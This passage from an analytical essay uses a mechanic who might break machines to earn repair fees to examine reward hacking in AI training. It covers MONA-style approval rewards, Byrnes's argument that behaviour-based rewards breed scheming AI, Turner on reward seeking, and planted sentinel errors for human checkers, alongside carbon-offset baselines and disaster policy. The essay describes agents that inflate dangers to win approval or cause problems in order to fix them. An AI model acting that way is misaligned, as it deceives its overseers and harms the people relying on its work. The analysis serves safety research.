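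This is close to what the owner wants from a mechanic, who should repair a broken machine but have no reason to break it. If the breakdown is the delicate part and the training calculation holds it at its natural rate, the mechanic loses 0.5 by loosening a bolt and gains nothing. A repair after a real breakdown still earns 3.

But servicing also works by changing whether the machine breaks down. Under the repair fee, cutting the path removes the lost business of 0.6 a month from the mechanic's calculation but leaves the cost of 1, so the mechanic still won't service the machine. Under the charge of 10 per breakdown, servicing saves the mechanic 2.2 a month for a cost of 1. Cutting the path removes that saving from the calculation, so the mechanic no longer has a reason to service the machine. Removing the reward for causing problems in this way also removes the reward for preventing them,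 unless the owner pays for prevention separately.

This approach also removes only the motive to cause problems. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested it on a simulated recommendation system, treating the users' preferences as delicate. The preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted because users in this simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their tastes. Similarly, a mechanic who gains nothing from breakdowns may still cause some through clumsiness, and a reward that ignores his work's effect on breakdowns gives him no reason to take more care.

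The method also requires the designer to know what would have happened by default. The researchers note that experiments generally cannot reveal these effects once they extend over more than one time step. A simulator can reveal them. Without one, designers may have to use a rule of thumb, such as assuming that the delicate part does not change.

### Byrnes's case that visible actions are not enough

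Some critics think that adding actions to the record still leaves out what matters most. Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. That covers nearly all rewards in use, including grades for visible steps. He argues that such rewards will eventually produce AI that schemes, meaning it acts cooperatively while looking for chances to do something terrible.

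Byrnes's argument has the same form as the proof above, with motives in place of causes. A penalty for stealing is the same as a penalty for getting caught stealing, because the overseer can only punish the thefts it discovers. No overseer catches every violation, and the agent gains something from each one that is missed. Training therefore rewards "follow the rules" only some of the time but rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" consistently. Byrnes expects the second motive to prevail over many rounds.

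One reply is to set traps, fake opportunities to misbehave that the overseer punishes the agent for taking. Byrnes recommends traps as a check on an agent but doubts that they would change what it wants. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes learns which escapes fail, but he still wants to leave and would walk out if a riot opened the gates. Another reply is that learning algorithms favor simple rules, and a rule without exceptions is simpler. Byrnes points out that existing systems can learn that Pac-Man's ghosts are bad to touch except when they turn blue, so he sees little difficulty in an agent learning an exception for violations that nobody will notice.

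The identical-records proof supports part of this. If two motives have produced the same visible behavior throughout training, a behaviorist reward cannot have reinforced one more than the other. But it doesn't follow that the agent has the worse motive, since its starting tendencies could determine which one it has. Byrnes needs the further claim that undetected violations happen often enough during training to favor the worse motive. He admits that his argument isn't conclusive, because training often fails to find strategies that would score well. He is also writing mainly about a future, brain-like kind of AI, and he extends the argument to language models only if reinforcement learning comes to supply most of their ability.

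Byrnes favors a reward that depends partly on what goes on inside the agent. He thinks human brains have something like this. People can feel proud or ashamed just by imagining how a friend would see them, even when no friend will ever find out. A mechanic with such a conscience would feel bad about the bolt while loosening it, with no need for a camera. Byrnes does not claim to know how to build such a reward.

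### What an overseer fails to see

The remedies that rely on approval also have a more ordinary weakness, because the overseer may not recognize good prevention. An overseer might approve of a mechanic who polishes the casing but not of one who replaces a healthy-looking belt because its sound has changed slightly. Farquhar and colleagues answer that approval need not be perfect. In Camera Dropbox, they added noise to an ideal approval signal and found that the agent could still learn the task without hacking, although with heavy noise it had to optimize over more steps at a time. They also suggest that an overseer could commission research or consult a prediction market. But better forecasts can lead the overseer to approve reward hacking. Traders betting on the loan experiment might spot the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then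 approve the summary without knowing why it worked.

Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with simple models trained on examples to predict good and bad behavior. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9 percent of the time. This was a small pilot, mostly with a single run per configuration, and the best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that mostly fails at its task has few opportunities to cheat, as Heath acknowledges, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The low success rate may come from too little training.

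A second drawback of relying on approval is that an AI would miss strategies whose value is clear only from their results. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, known as "Move 37", that looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would limit what an AI can do. This drawback could be serious for prevention, where the best precaution may be one that nobody understands until the breakdown figures come in. A rival proposal is to show overseers the simulated consequences before they judge, which did better than foresight in one experiment.

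The defenders answer that Go has a perfect measure of winning. When the measure may be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery or an exploit, and the overseer can't tell which. They also prove that MONA does not limit an agent to copying its overseer. If approval equals the true value of continuing with an expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. If it equals the true value of continuing with the best possible policy, the agent matches that policy. In practice, nobody knows these values. The defenders consider MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and propose it for stronger ones, whose mistakes overseers may no longer be able to detect.

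### Paying for precautions invites false alarms

Approval also creates a new way to cheat. A mechanic paid for repairs gains from real breakdowns, but one paid for precautions can gain just by persuading the owner that a breakdown is coming.

The table gives the mechanic's expected gain for one month, compared with leaving the machine alone. The last column is for a machine that can never break, although the owner believes it is like the others.

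| How the owner rewards the mechanic | Useful service | Loosening a bolt in a quiet month | Service against an invented danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per repair | −1.6 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Charge of 10 per breakdown | 1.2 | −11.5 | −1 |
| 4 per repair, later reward replaced by approval | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 4 per repair, breakdowns fixed at their natural rate | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

The mechanic gains from inventing a danger only when he is rewarded by approval, and he then gains exactly as much as he would from a real one. If he convinces the owner that a neglected machine would break down with probability 0.65 and a serviced one with probability 0.05, the approval rises to 6 and his gain to 5. The machine then runs smoothly, as he promised. This seems to confirm his warning, because the record looks the same whether he averted a real danger or invented one.

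Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. They suggest that agents could explain their actions before the overseer rates them, but warn that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely. Similarly, a mechanic who has to justify each service has a chance to exaggerate each time.

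MONA does help against fraud that takes more than one step. Suppose the mechanic tampers with a vibration sensor so that it shows a fault, then earns approval for treating the fault. The tampering and the approval fall into different steps, so the later approval does not reward the tampering. But overstating the danger while asking for permission to service the machine takes only one step, so the overseer has to recognize the exaggeration without MONA's help.

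The owner could instead pay a flat 1 for each service, just enough to cover its cost. The mechanic would then gain nothing by inventing a danger or by looking for a real one. To pay more for real dangers than for invented ones, the owner has to know how often the machine would break down without the service. The mechanic often has the best estimate, but he profits if it is too high, just as a seller of forest carbon credits profits from an inflated forecast of logging.

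## The view that manufactured problems are rare

An owner pays for a camera on the bolts, a trained overseer and an estimate of natural breakdowns partly to stop sabotage. A skeptic can reply that hardly any mechanics sabotage machines. On this view, the incentive exists in theory, but mechanics nearly always have stronger reasons not to act on it, and it may not influence an AI agent at all.

### When causing a problem pays

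Let R be the reward for fixing a problem, c_fix the cost of fixing it and c_cause the cost of causing it. Let q be the chance of detection, and L everything the culprit then loses. When nothing would otherwise have gone wrong, causing a problem pays only if

R − c_fix − c_cause > qL

For the mechanic who earns 4 per repair, the left side is 4 − 1 − 0.5 = 2.5. The right side, which the earlier calculations left out, is the expected penalty. Suppose that being caught would cost him 100, which is ten years of honest earnings at 9 a year plus 10 in compensation for the owner's lost output. If the owner has a 1 percent chance of detecting each loosened bolt, the expected penalty is 1 and the mechanic gains 1.5 from sabotage. At 5 percent, the expected penalty is 5 and he loses 2.5. He breaks even at 2.5 percent. Even this small risk cancels the gain, because he would be risking ten years of earnings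 for a single fee.

| Mechanic's situation | Gain before any penalty | Expected penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of 4 per repair, loosens a bolt, 1 percent detection | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Fee of 4 per repair, loosens a bolt, 5 percent detection | 2.5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| Fixed wage, loosens a bolt, 1 percent detection | −1.5 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Fee of 4 per repair, ignores a failing bearing, 0.1 percent detection | 3 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

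Many jobs fail the condition even without a penalty. A nurse or network engineer on a salary earns the same however many problems come up, so R is zero and an extra problem only adds work. Praise or promotion can take the place of a fee, and people in some workplaces do admire whoever fixes an urgent problem. But the mechanic on a fixed wage would have to value that admiration at more than 1.5 per breakdown to gain from causing one, even if he were certain never to get caught.

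Colleagues raise q, because someone in a shared workshop might see the mechanic loosen the bolt. Professional norms raise c_cause. If the mechanic would give up 3 to avoid feeling ashamed of the sabotage, c_cause rises from 0.5 to 3.5 and the left side falls to −0.5, so he leaves the bolt alone even when nobody is around.

Repeated sabotage also raises q. An owner with many machines of the same kind knows that an unserviced one breaks down about three times a year. A mechanic who loosens a bolt in one out of every three quiet months raises that to six. Chance alone would produce six or more breakdowns in about 5 percent of years, but twelve or more in less than 1 percent of two-year periods. The saboteur needs many fees to make much money, and each breakdown he causes adds to the evidence against him. An owner who has only one machine and doesn't know its normal failure rate lacks this protection.

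An honest mechanic who skips the servicing reduces the owner's output by 24 a year, while a saboteur who breaks the machine in every quiet month reduces it by 90. More than a quarter of mechanics would have to be saboteurs of this kind for sabotage to reduce owners' output as much as ordinary neglect does. A skeptic could therefore accept all of the earlier sections on incentives and still advise the owner to spend money on rewarding maintenance before spending any on catching saboteurs.

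The skeptic has a good case about loosened bolts, but not about every kind of manufactured problem. The argument is much weaker for a mechanic who hears a bearing failing and keeps quiet. He spends nothing to cause the breakdown and runs almost no risk of being caught, so he earns more by staying silent than by sabotage, as the last row of the table shows.

### Agents with no use for money

Bonuses and profit shares motivate people because people want the money. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that this self-interest is "arguably absent" in AI agents, so the law and economics of human agents apply to them only in part. He thinks AI agents often fail from incompetence, as when a customer service agent in an unfamiliar situation misstates company policy. He also cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that programming an AI to care about its own resources would create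 the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

Kolt doesn't write about manufactured problems, but a skeptic can apply his point to the payoff condition. If an agent places no value on the repair fee, R is zero for it and it has no financial reason to break the machine. But L is also zero, so if the agent has another reason to break things, a fine or the threat of dismissal won't stop it. The company that collects the fees for the agent's repairs still has the same financial incentive as a mechanic.

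Kolt qualifies the claim. In early 2025 he saw limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue self-interest, and he pointed out that the legal scholars who had firmly ruled it out wrote decades before the recent advances in AI. He also observed that agents without self-interest can still deceive their users or misuse confidential information.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su 2026) gives the skeptic some support. Su ran two language models on 60 personal-assistant tasks, 240 runs in all, and found that framing the prompt in terms of incentives had no detectable effect on how often they succeeded. But a policy that allocated computing resources to the agents raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 percent, which fits Kolt's point about competence. Su measured success at ordinary tasks, though, so the result doesn't show whether an agent would break something to fix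 it. Rewards in training also differ from incentives promised in a prompt, because they change the agent whether or not it cares about them.

### What reward does to a learning agent

Kolt quotes two other legal scholars, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots may not care about money but "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize." If that were true of an agent trained on repair fees, its indifference to money would not keep it from creating problems to fix. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputes the assumption behind this, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and that an agent trained this way need not come to want reward.

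In Turner's example, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot is probably processing information about trash at those moments, so training strengthens its habits of recognizing and grabbing trash. Even if the robot later learns that pressing the button would train it to press the button more, nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes without making this their goal.

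He also addresses the theorems which guarantee that some learning algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward. Those theorems require more exploration than any real-world agent can carry out, because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. A repair agent, for example, may never try loosening a bolt. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in each training run, and it trains for 100,000 runs, the chance that it never loosens one is about 90 percent, and in that case it never earns the fee that would reinforce the habit. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* makes a related point with a simplified learning model, in which the solution that training settles on can depend heavily on which strategies the model tries first.

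The skeptic can rely on this argument about exploration, but Turner's argument about motives helps less than it seems to. He argued against the idea that a trained agent will pursue the reward signal itself. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) distinguishes pursuing reward from specification gaming, where an agent finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. He says leading models often do this. Breaking a machine and then repairing it is closer to specification gaming, since the agent earns the fee through a real repair, without tampering with the payment system.

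Turner's account even suggests how an agent could learn to loosen bolts without aiming for reward. If every breakdown in training happens by itself, the agent gets the same reward whether its goal is to get the machine running or to carry out repairs. An agent that ended up valuing repairs for their own sake would have a reason to break machines as soon as it got the chance.

### Selection without a motive

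An agent may do what earns repair fees because it predicts the fees, or because a selection process has kept the behaviors that earned fees and dropped the others. *Optimisation* (2026), an essay on this distinction, warns against confusing the two and notes that real cases often mix them. The skeptic's doubts about motive don't apply to selection, and an agent that can predict the fees doesn't need to stumble on the strategy.

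Selection can act on any behavior that varies, affects success and passes from one generation to the next. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, showed how this could lower the quality of research in a simulated scientific community where no one cheats. Laboratories differ in their methods, and the methods of those that publish more spread because these laboratories train more students or attract more imitators. Selection for high output leads to poorer methods and more false findings. Making laboratories repeat each other's studies slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Smaldino and McElreath also note that a strategy for gaming a measure can become common even if it is rarely invented, as long as it succeeds and others copy it.

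The same can happen among mechanics, even if none of them means to break a machine. Suppose one in a thousand checks machines so sloppily that he shakes a bolt loose in every quiet month. With 1 percent detection, he earns 22.5 a year after expected penalties, while a careful mechanic who only repairs earns 9. If each method's share of the trade grows in proportion to its earnings, the ratio of sloppy to careful mechanics rises by a factor of 2.5 a year. After eight years, sloppy mechanics have about 60 percent of the trade.

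At 5 percent detection, the sloppy mechanic loses 13.5 a year and goes out of business. Selection therefore depends on the same payoff condition as a calculating mechanic's choice, even if no one does the calculation. The skeptic can still rely on high penalties to keep manufactured problems rare, but can no longer rely on mechanics' good intentions.

Selection for a flawed measure doesn't always make things worse. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) changed the model of research so that laboratories could put effort into theory and choose hypotheses that were more likely to be true. Simply having that choice promoted better science, even under pressure to publish. So whether selection favors bad work depends partly on what other ways to succeed are available. The owner could make careful servicing profitable, so that a mechanic has a better way to compete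 than shaking bolts loose.

Training an AI agent resembles the spread of methods among mechanics. A capable language model was probably trained on the cobra story and many others like it, and can work out that a machine has to break before it can earn a repair fee. The skeptic's one-in-a-million figure might be reasonable if the first loosened bolt had to be an accident. If the model instead loosens a bolt deliberately in one run out of a thousand, there will be about a hundred chances for training to reinforce the behavior in 100,000 runs.

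Turner has given up one of his arguments for a similar reason. In 2022 he doubted that agents would think about reward early enough in training for it to become a goal. He later acknowledged that language models already know the concept when reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did, but still doesn't think standard training will produce it by itself. A commenter on Turner's later post went further, saying that models like OpenAI's o3 sometimes do strange new things, never explicitly rewarded in training, to "solve the task".

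A line of thought that is rare at the start of training won't necessarily stay rare. In the toy model of *Physics of RL* (2026), reasoning about reward can start very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. This may be because asking "what will get a good score here?" helps with every kind of task, while a trick for fixing pumps helps only with pumps. A toy model can't show how often this happens in real training.

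### Observations that would count

The number of saboteurs caught is weak evidence of how common sabotage is. Ten known cases would correspond to about a thousand acts of sabotage if 1 percent were detected, and about two hundred if 5 percent were. Poor detection also makes sabotage more profitable. Few culprits would be known if sabotage were rare, but also if owners were bad at noticing it.

A better test is to compare how often problems occur under different kinds of pay, which doesn't depend on catching anyone. If similar machines broke down equally often whether mechanics earned fees or wages, that would support the skeptic. If breakdowns rose after the owner introduced a fee, that would count against the skeptic, although the mechanics might simply have stopped servicing the machines. The evidence against the skeptic would be stronger if the extra breakdowns occurred mostly where fees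 were high and inspections rare, and if they were of a kind that neglect doesn't cause. Carbon markets and fire services offer some such comparisons.

For AI agents, the strongest evidence that manufactured problems are rare would come from a test in which agents could easily break things, were rewarded for fixing them, trained for a long time and still left working machines alone. Good behavior from an agent that had no way to break anything would prove nothing. The view would be weaker if agents began to cause problems without any example or hint, and weaker still if stronger models did so more often, since that would suggest they were working out the strategy for themselves. A low rate would also be less reassuring for software than for mechanics, because software can do far more jobs. An agent that breaks something in one job out of ten thousand may look trustworthy in a short trial,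 but it would cause about a hundred problems across a million jobs.

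## Whether a problem that never happened can be credited

The owner can compare breakdown rates to look for sabotage, and can use the same kind of comparison to credit an honest mechanic with prevention overall, but not in a particular month. Servicing prevented a breakdown in only about twenty of every ninety-five quiet months, so there is about a 21 percent chance that it did so in any one of them, and the owner can't refine that estimate from the records.

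Comparing many cases can show that a measure prevents problems, even when no one can tell which ones it prevented. A vaccine trial can show that the vaccine halved the number of infections, although no healthy participant learns whether they would have fallen ill without it. Similarly, an owner who services one group of machines but not a similar group can credit the policy of servicing with any reduction in breakdowns.

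### How many cases a comparison takes

Suppose the owner wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between the groups, and accepts a 5 percent risk of finding one where none exists. If p₁ is the failure rate without prevention and p₂ the rate with it, a standard approximation for the number of cases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

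The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance.

| Failure rate without prevention | Failure rate with prevention | Cases needed in each group | Expected failures in the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 5 percent | about 46 | 12 and 2 |
| 1 percent | 0.5 percent | about 4,700 | 47 and 24 |
| 1 percent | 0.9 percent | about 148,000 | 1,480 and 1,330 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | about 470,000 | 47 and 24 |

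The mechanic's servicing, in the first row, has such a large effect that the owner could detect it with two machines in about four years, though the formula is only approximate with so few breakdowns. If the machines failed in only 1 percent of months and servicing halved that rate, the owner would need nearly 400 years to detect the effect with two machines.

The second and fourth rows require the same number of failures, because months without failures provide very little information by themselves. When failures are rare and prevention halves them, n is close to 47/p₁, so a problem that is a hundred times rarer requires a comparison a hundred times larger. A company with millions of similar software jobs can run a comparison that large, but a country can't do so to find out whether it has prevented a once-in-a-century flood.

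The serviced and unserviced groups also have to be alike. The older machine in the earlier example breaks down in 25 percent of months when the mechanic services it, and so does the newer one when nobody does. An owner who sends the mechanic to the older machine and compares the two will conclude that servicing is useless. Choosing which machines to service by coin toss avoids this, but leaves some unserviced. Forty-six unserviced months would lead to about nine extra breakdowns, which is tolerable for a box-making machine but much less so for an aircraft engine.

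### Managers who see only the rescue

Even when the evidence is available, managers often draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) drew on more than a dozen case studies of companies to explain why programs that prevent defects so often die out. The title quotes an engineer at a car company.

In Repenning and Sterman's model, output depends on how many hours people work and on the capability of the process, which is how much usable output each hour yields. Capability grows when people spend time on maintenance, training and finding the causes of defects, and it decays when they stop. Managers who miss a target can close the gap by demanding more work, a feedback loop they call "work harder", or by improving capability, the "work smarter" loop. Improving capability raises output only after a delay,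 which is months for a simple machine and sometimes years for product development.

Production and maintenance compete for the same hours. Once people have given up their breaks and evenings, they meet a rising target by skipping maintenance. This "shortcuts" loop works at first, since a machine that nobody stops for servicing keeps producing. Capability then declines and output falls short of the target again, so managers demand still more work, which leaves even less time for maintenance. This cycle, called "reinvestment", can also work in the other direction, with fewer breakdowns freeing time to prevent more of them, but in most of the companies studied it kept reducing capability.

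Managers prolong the decline in output by mistaking its cause. Suppose a factory needs six more productive hours a week from each worker. Under pressure, workers find two by cutting breaks and four by cutting training and improvement. The manager sees the extra output and concludes that each worker had been slacking for six hours a week, three times the true figure. When the neglected process fails months later, the manager blames the workers for the low output and applies the same pressure again. Repenning and Sterman call this the self-confirming attribution error. Companies in this cycle also promote the people who rescue late projects, and those people tend to favor others like themselves.

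Two of the case studies show how companies improved their maintenance. In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont found that, relative to the value of its plants, it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance than the industry leaders, yet its plants ran 10 to 15 percent less of the time. A team there built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a game, in which players who planned their maintenance saw costs rise before they fell. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at the plants that had adopted the program by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that hadn't. At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months of a similar program, but the average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58.

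We can credit prevention as a policy from the Du Pont comparison, just as the owner could by comparing two groups of machines. But it wasn't a randomized trial, and if the best-run plants joined first, that would explain part of the gap. The evidence for the managers' mistake is weaker, consisting mainly of interviews in which managers blamed undisciplined engineers and engineers blamed a lack of time. These accounts fit the model but don't measure how much of the neglect the mistake explains.

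### Voters who reward disaster relief

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines records of federal disaster spending, storm and flood damage, and votes in more than 3,000 US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Its regression in effect compares each county with itself over time, adjusting for national swings, disaster damage and the county's previous vote.

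Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

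Healy and Malhotra used the same data to estimate the value of preparedness spending. A 1 percent increase in spending over two election cycles was associated with 0.105 percent less damage in the next cycle. The government spent an average of $670 million over two cycles, and disasters caused about $47 billion in damage per cycle. A 1 percent increase in spending, or $6.7 million, would therefore prevent $49.4 million in damage, a return of $7.37 per dollar. Including later cycles, with 4 percent interest and 6 percent annual wear on the projects, raises the estimated return to about $15 per dollar.

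This often-repeated figure is uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly $1.60 to $13 per dollar for a single cycle. It is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra warn that the next project would probably return less. Still, even the low end of the range exceeds the dollar spent, and the estimate did not require identifying any particular house that would have flooded.

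Healy and Malhotra suggest that one possible reason voters ignore preparedness is that they can't see the disasters it prevents. Their results fit at least as well with another explanation, that voters reward only spending that goes directly to individuals. Voters rewarded relief paid to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. They gave no detectable credit for relief that went to communities, such as grants for clearing debris, although people can see debris disappear. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward prevention that paid them directly.

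Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent would give prevention priority over relief, while 20 percent preferred relief. They also asked about hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief. Raising prevention spending improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending did. In real elections, voters approved 9 of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of legislative referendums in general.

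The two studies are compatible because Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had spent, while a county's voters may never hear that a levee exists until it fails. *Preparation versus relief* (2021), a WashU news article on another study, likewise reports that people oppose preparedness spending because of missing information and misconceptions rather than a lack of experience with disasters. Politicians may also be misjudging voters. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a research summary from the 2035 Initiative, reports that voters want more money for both preparedness and relief, but legislators are more willing to spend on relief.

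A lack of information may explain much of why voters give so little credit for prevention. Publicity could inform them, but they would then rely on politicians to describe the danger, and politicians, like the owner's mechanic, can gain by exaggerating it.

### The Year 2000 problem

Comparison is much harder when everybody takes the same precaution at the same time. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars, by common estimates, correcting their software before the year 2000. The lack of major failures that night fits equally well with Kayyem's view that the work succeeded and the skeptics' view that the danger was exaggerated.

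For a single program, it is unusually easy to check what would have happened without the correction. A programmer can keep an uncorrected copy, set its clock forward and run it. Tests of this sort found plenty of real faults, but they couldn't show how much harm the faults would have caused. A bill dated 1900 might have taken a clerk an hour to correct, or the same fault might have stopped payments to thousands of suppliers. The total harm depends on how fast staff would have noticed and repaired the failures, and how far the failures would have spread in the meantime.

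Skeptics of the Y2K effort point out that Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet had no disaster either. This is decent evidence that the most careful countries spent some of their money on small risks, but much weaker evidence that the whole effort was unnecessary. The late starters relied less on computers, and much of their software came from foreign suppliers who had already corrected it. If repairs made in one country also protect another, comparing the two understates what the repairs achieved. The size of the averted harm is still in dispute because nobody can observe what would have happened if no country had prepared.

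### Paying for trees that nobody cut down

Carbon markets put a price on particular events that did not happen. The developer of a forest project forecasts how much forest people would clear without the project, protects the area, and sells credits for the difference between the forecast and the actual loss. Companies buy the credits to offset their own emissions. The developer earns more when the forecast, known as the counterfactual baseline, is higher.

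*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) examined 26 project sites in six countries on three continents. It replaced each forecast with a baseline drawn from what happened in other forests, using a technique called synthetic control. The technique combines unprotected areas into a weighted mix that behaved like the project area before the project began. What happens to the mix afterwards is an estimate of what would have happened to the project area without the project.

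Suppose a forest was losing 80 hectares a year before its project started, while area A was losing 60 and area B 100. The average of A and B was also 80, so it is a plausible basis for estimating what the forest would have lost without the project. Over the next five years, A loses 300 hectares and B loses 600, an average of 450, while the protected forest loses 400. The developer had forecast a loss of 1,000 hectares without the project and sells credits for the 600-hectare difference, but the comparison supports credits for only 50.

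West and colleagues found that most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and that the others had reduced it by much less than claimed. They attribute this to the gap between the forecasts and what later happened in the comparison areas.

A forest developer can earn credits for preventing losses that were never going to happen, even without lying. Unlike the operator of a plant that earns industrial-gas credits, the developer doesn't have to create any pollution to clean up. Suppose two forests would each lose 500 hectares with or without a project. One developer forecasts a loss of 300 hectares without the project and the other forecasts 700, so the forecasts are right on average. The first developer sells no credits, but the second sells credits for 200 hectares that were never in danger. Nobody has to pay when a forecast is too low, so the errors don't cancel out.

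The industry disputed the findings. Verra, which runs a registry of carbon projects, issued a technical review on the day the study appeared in print. *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) calls the study's conclusions "patently unreliable" and says the study left out two of the 26 sites it claimed to have analyzed. By Verra's count, its registry then had 93 projects of this type, with 124 more on the way. The critique gives a fair reason not to apply the result to every forest credit, especially if the projects studied were unusual, but it doesn't show that the credits from the projects West and colleagues tested were sound.

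A more basic weakness of synthetic control is that it predicts a forest's future from its past. If a government had planned a road through a project area, the risk of deforestation would have been about to rise, and comparing the area with a mix of areas that had similar histories but no planned road would make a good project look useless. A developer's forecast can include the planned road, but it can also include a road that nobody was going to build.

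Poor baselines waste the buyers' money. *Forest carbon offsets are failing* (Jones and Lewis, 2023), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, concludes that this kind of offsetting is also making climate change worse. If a company emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and offsets it with a credit for a tonne that nobody saved, the atmosphere gains a tonne that the company counts as canceled.

West and colleagues call for urgent revisions to the way developers construct baselines, rather than an end to payments for avoided deforestation, so that projects keep an incentive to protect forests. If payments were based on comparison areas observed afterwards, the seller would no longer make the forecast but would bear more of the risk. If the price of beef fell and ranchers everywhere stopped clearing land, a well-run project would have little to sell after years of work.

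### Checkers with almost nothing to catch

Success at preventing errors can also make further prevention harder to pay for. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a version of this for people who check the output of an AI system. The AI makes an error with probability p. A checker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a personal cost c(e), and corrects an error with probability q(e). The final answer is therefore right with probability

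1 − p(1 − q(e))

The employer can't observe effort, so pay depends only on which answers turn out to be right.

The theorems assume that each additional bit of effort costs the checker at least as much as the last and improves detection no more than the last, and that full effort catches every error. They also assume that checkers know the AI's error rate, p, and the payment rule, maximize their own expected payoff, and never receive a negative payment. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers and checkers don't mind risk, keeping effort above any fixed level requires an expected payment of at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on that level. As p approaches zero, the required payment grows without bound.

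Suppose q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and the employer pays R for each correct answer. The checker gains Rp from each additional unit of effort and stops where this equals the marginal cost, e, so e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.8 when the AI errs in 10 percent of tasks, the employer must pay 8 per correct answer. The payment must rise to 80 if the AI errs in 1 percent of tasks, and to 8,000 if it errs in 1 in 10,000. The effort still costs the checker only 0.32 per task, and nearly all of the money goes to answers that would have been right anyway.

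More complex payment rules, such as a bonus for a flawless batch, have the same problem. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule in which a correct answer never lowers the pay, the required payment still grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero, though their lower bound rises much more slowly. For checkers who don't mind risk, the bound is proportional to log(1/p), so it doubles when p falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

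The ban on negative payments matters a great deal because a fine of 80 for each missed error would motivate the checker as strongly as a reward of 80 for each correct answer, and the checker would seldom have to pay it. But the fine has to grow as errors become rarer, and few workers could pay 8,000 for a single mistake. The theorem also doesn't establish whether constant effort is worth paying for. At an error rate of 1 percent, the checker in the example prevents 0.8 errors per hundred tasks for a total payment of about 8,000, which is worthwhile only if each error does at least about 10,000 in damage. If mistakes are harmless, it makes sense to check less as the AI improves.

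When the mistakes are dangerous, Yin and colleagues propose planting some. In a random share ρ of tasks, called sentinel tasks, the employer makes the AI give a wrong answer and pays the checker a bonus b for correcting it. In the example, the checker's effort becomes ρb, which doesn't depend on p. With errors planted in a tenth of the tasks and a bonus of 8, the checker again chooses an effort of 0.8. The expected bonus is 0.1 × 0.8 × 8 = 0.64 per task, however good the AI becomes, and the employer also bears the cost of preparing the sentinels.

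Planting errors also shrinks the sample the employer needs. Suppose a careful checker catches 80 percent of errors and a careless one catches 40 percent. If the AI errs on 1 percent of tasks, the earlier formula shows that telling the two apart takes about 3,900 ordinary tasks per checker using final error rates, but only about 20 planted errors per checker using catch rates.

The planted errors must look like real ones, or checkers will work hard only on the planted ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers slightly or reusing genuine mistakes that people have already corrected. In their experiments, reaching a given statistical precision cost about 80 percent less than with the alternatives on opinion-survey data, and about 70 percent less on protein data. But the experiments assumed that checkers' effort followed the formulas above, so the savings haven't been shown with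 real workers, who differ from one another and may not respond to pay so predictably.

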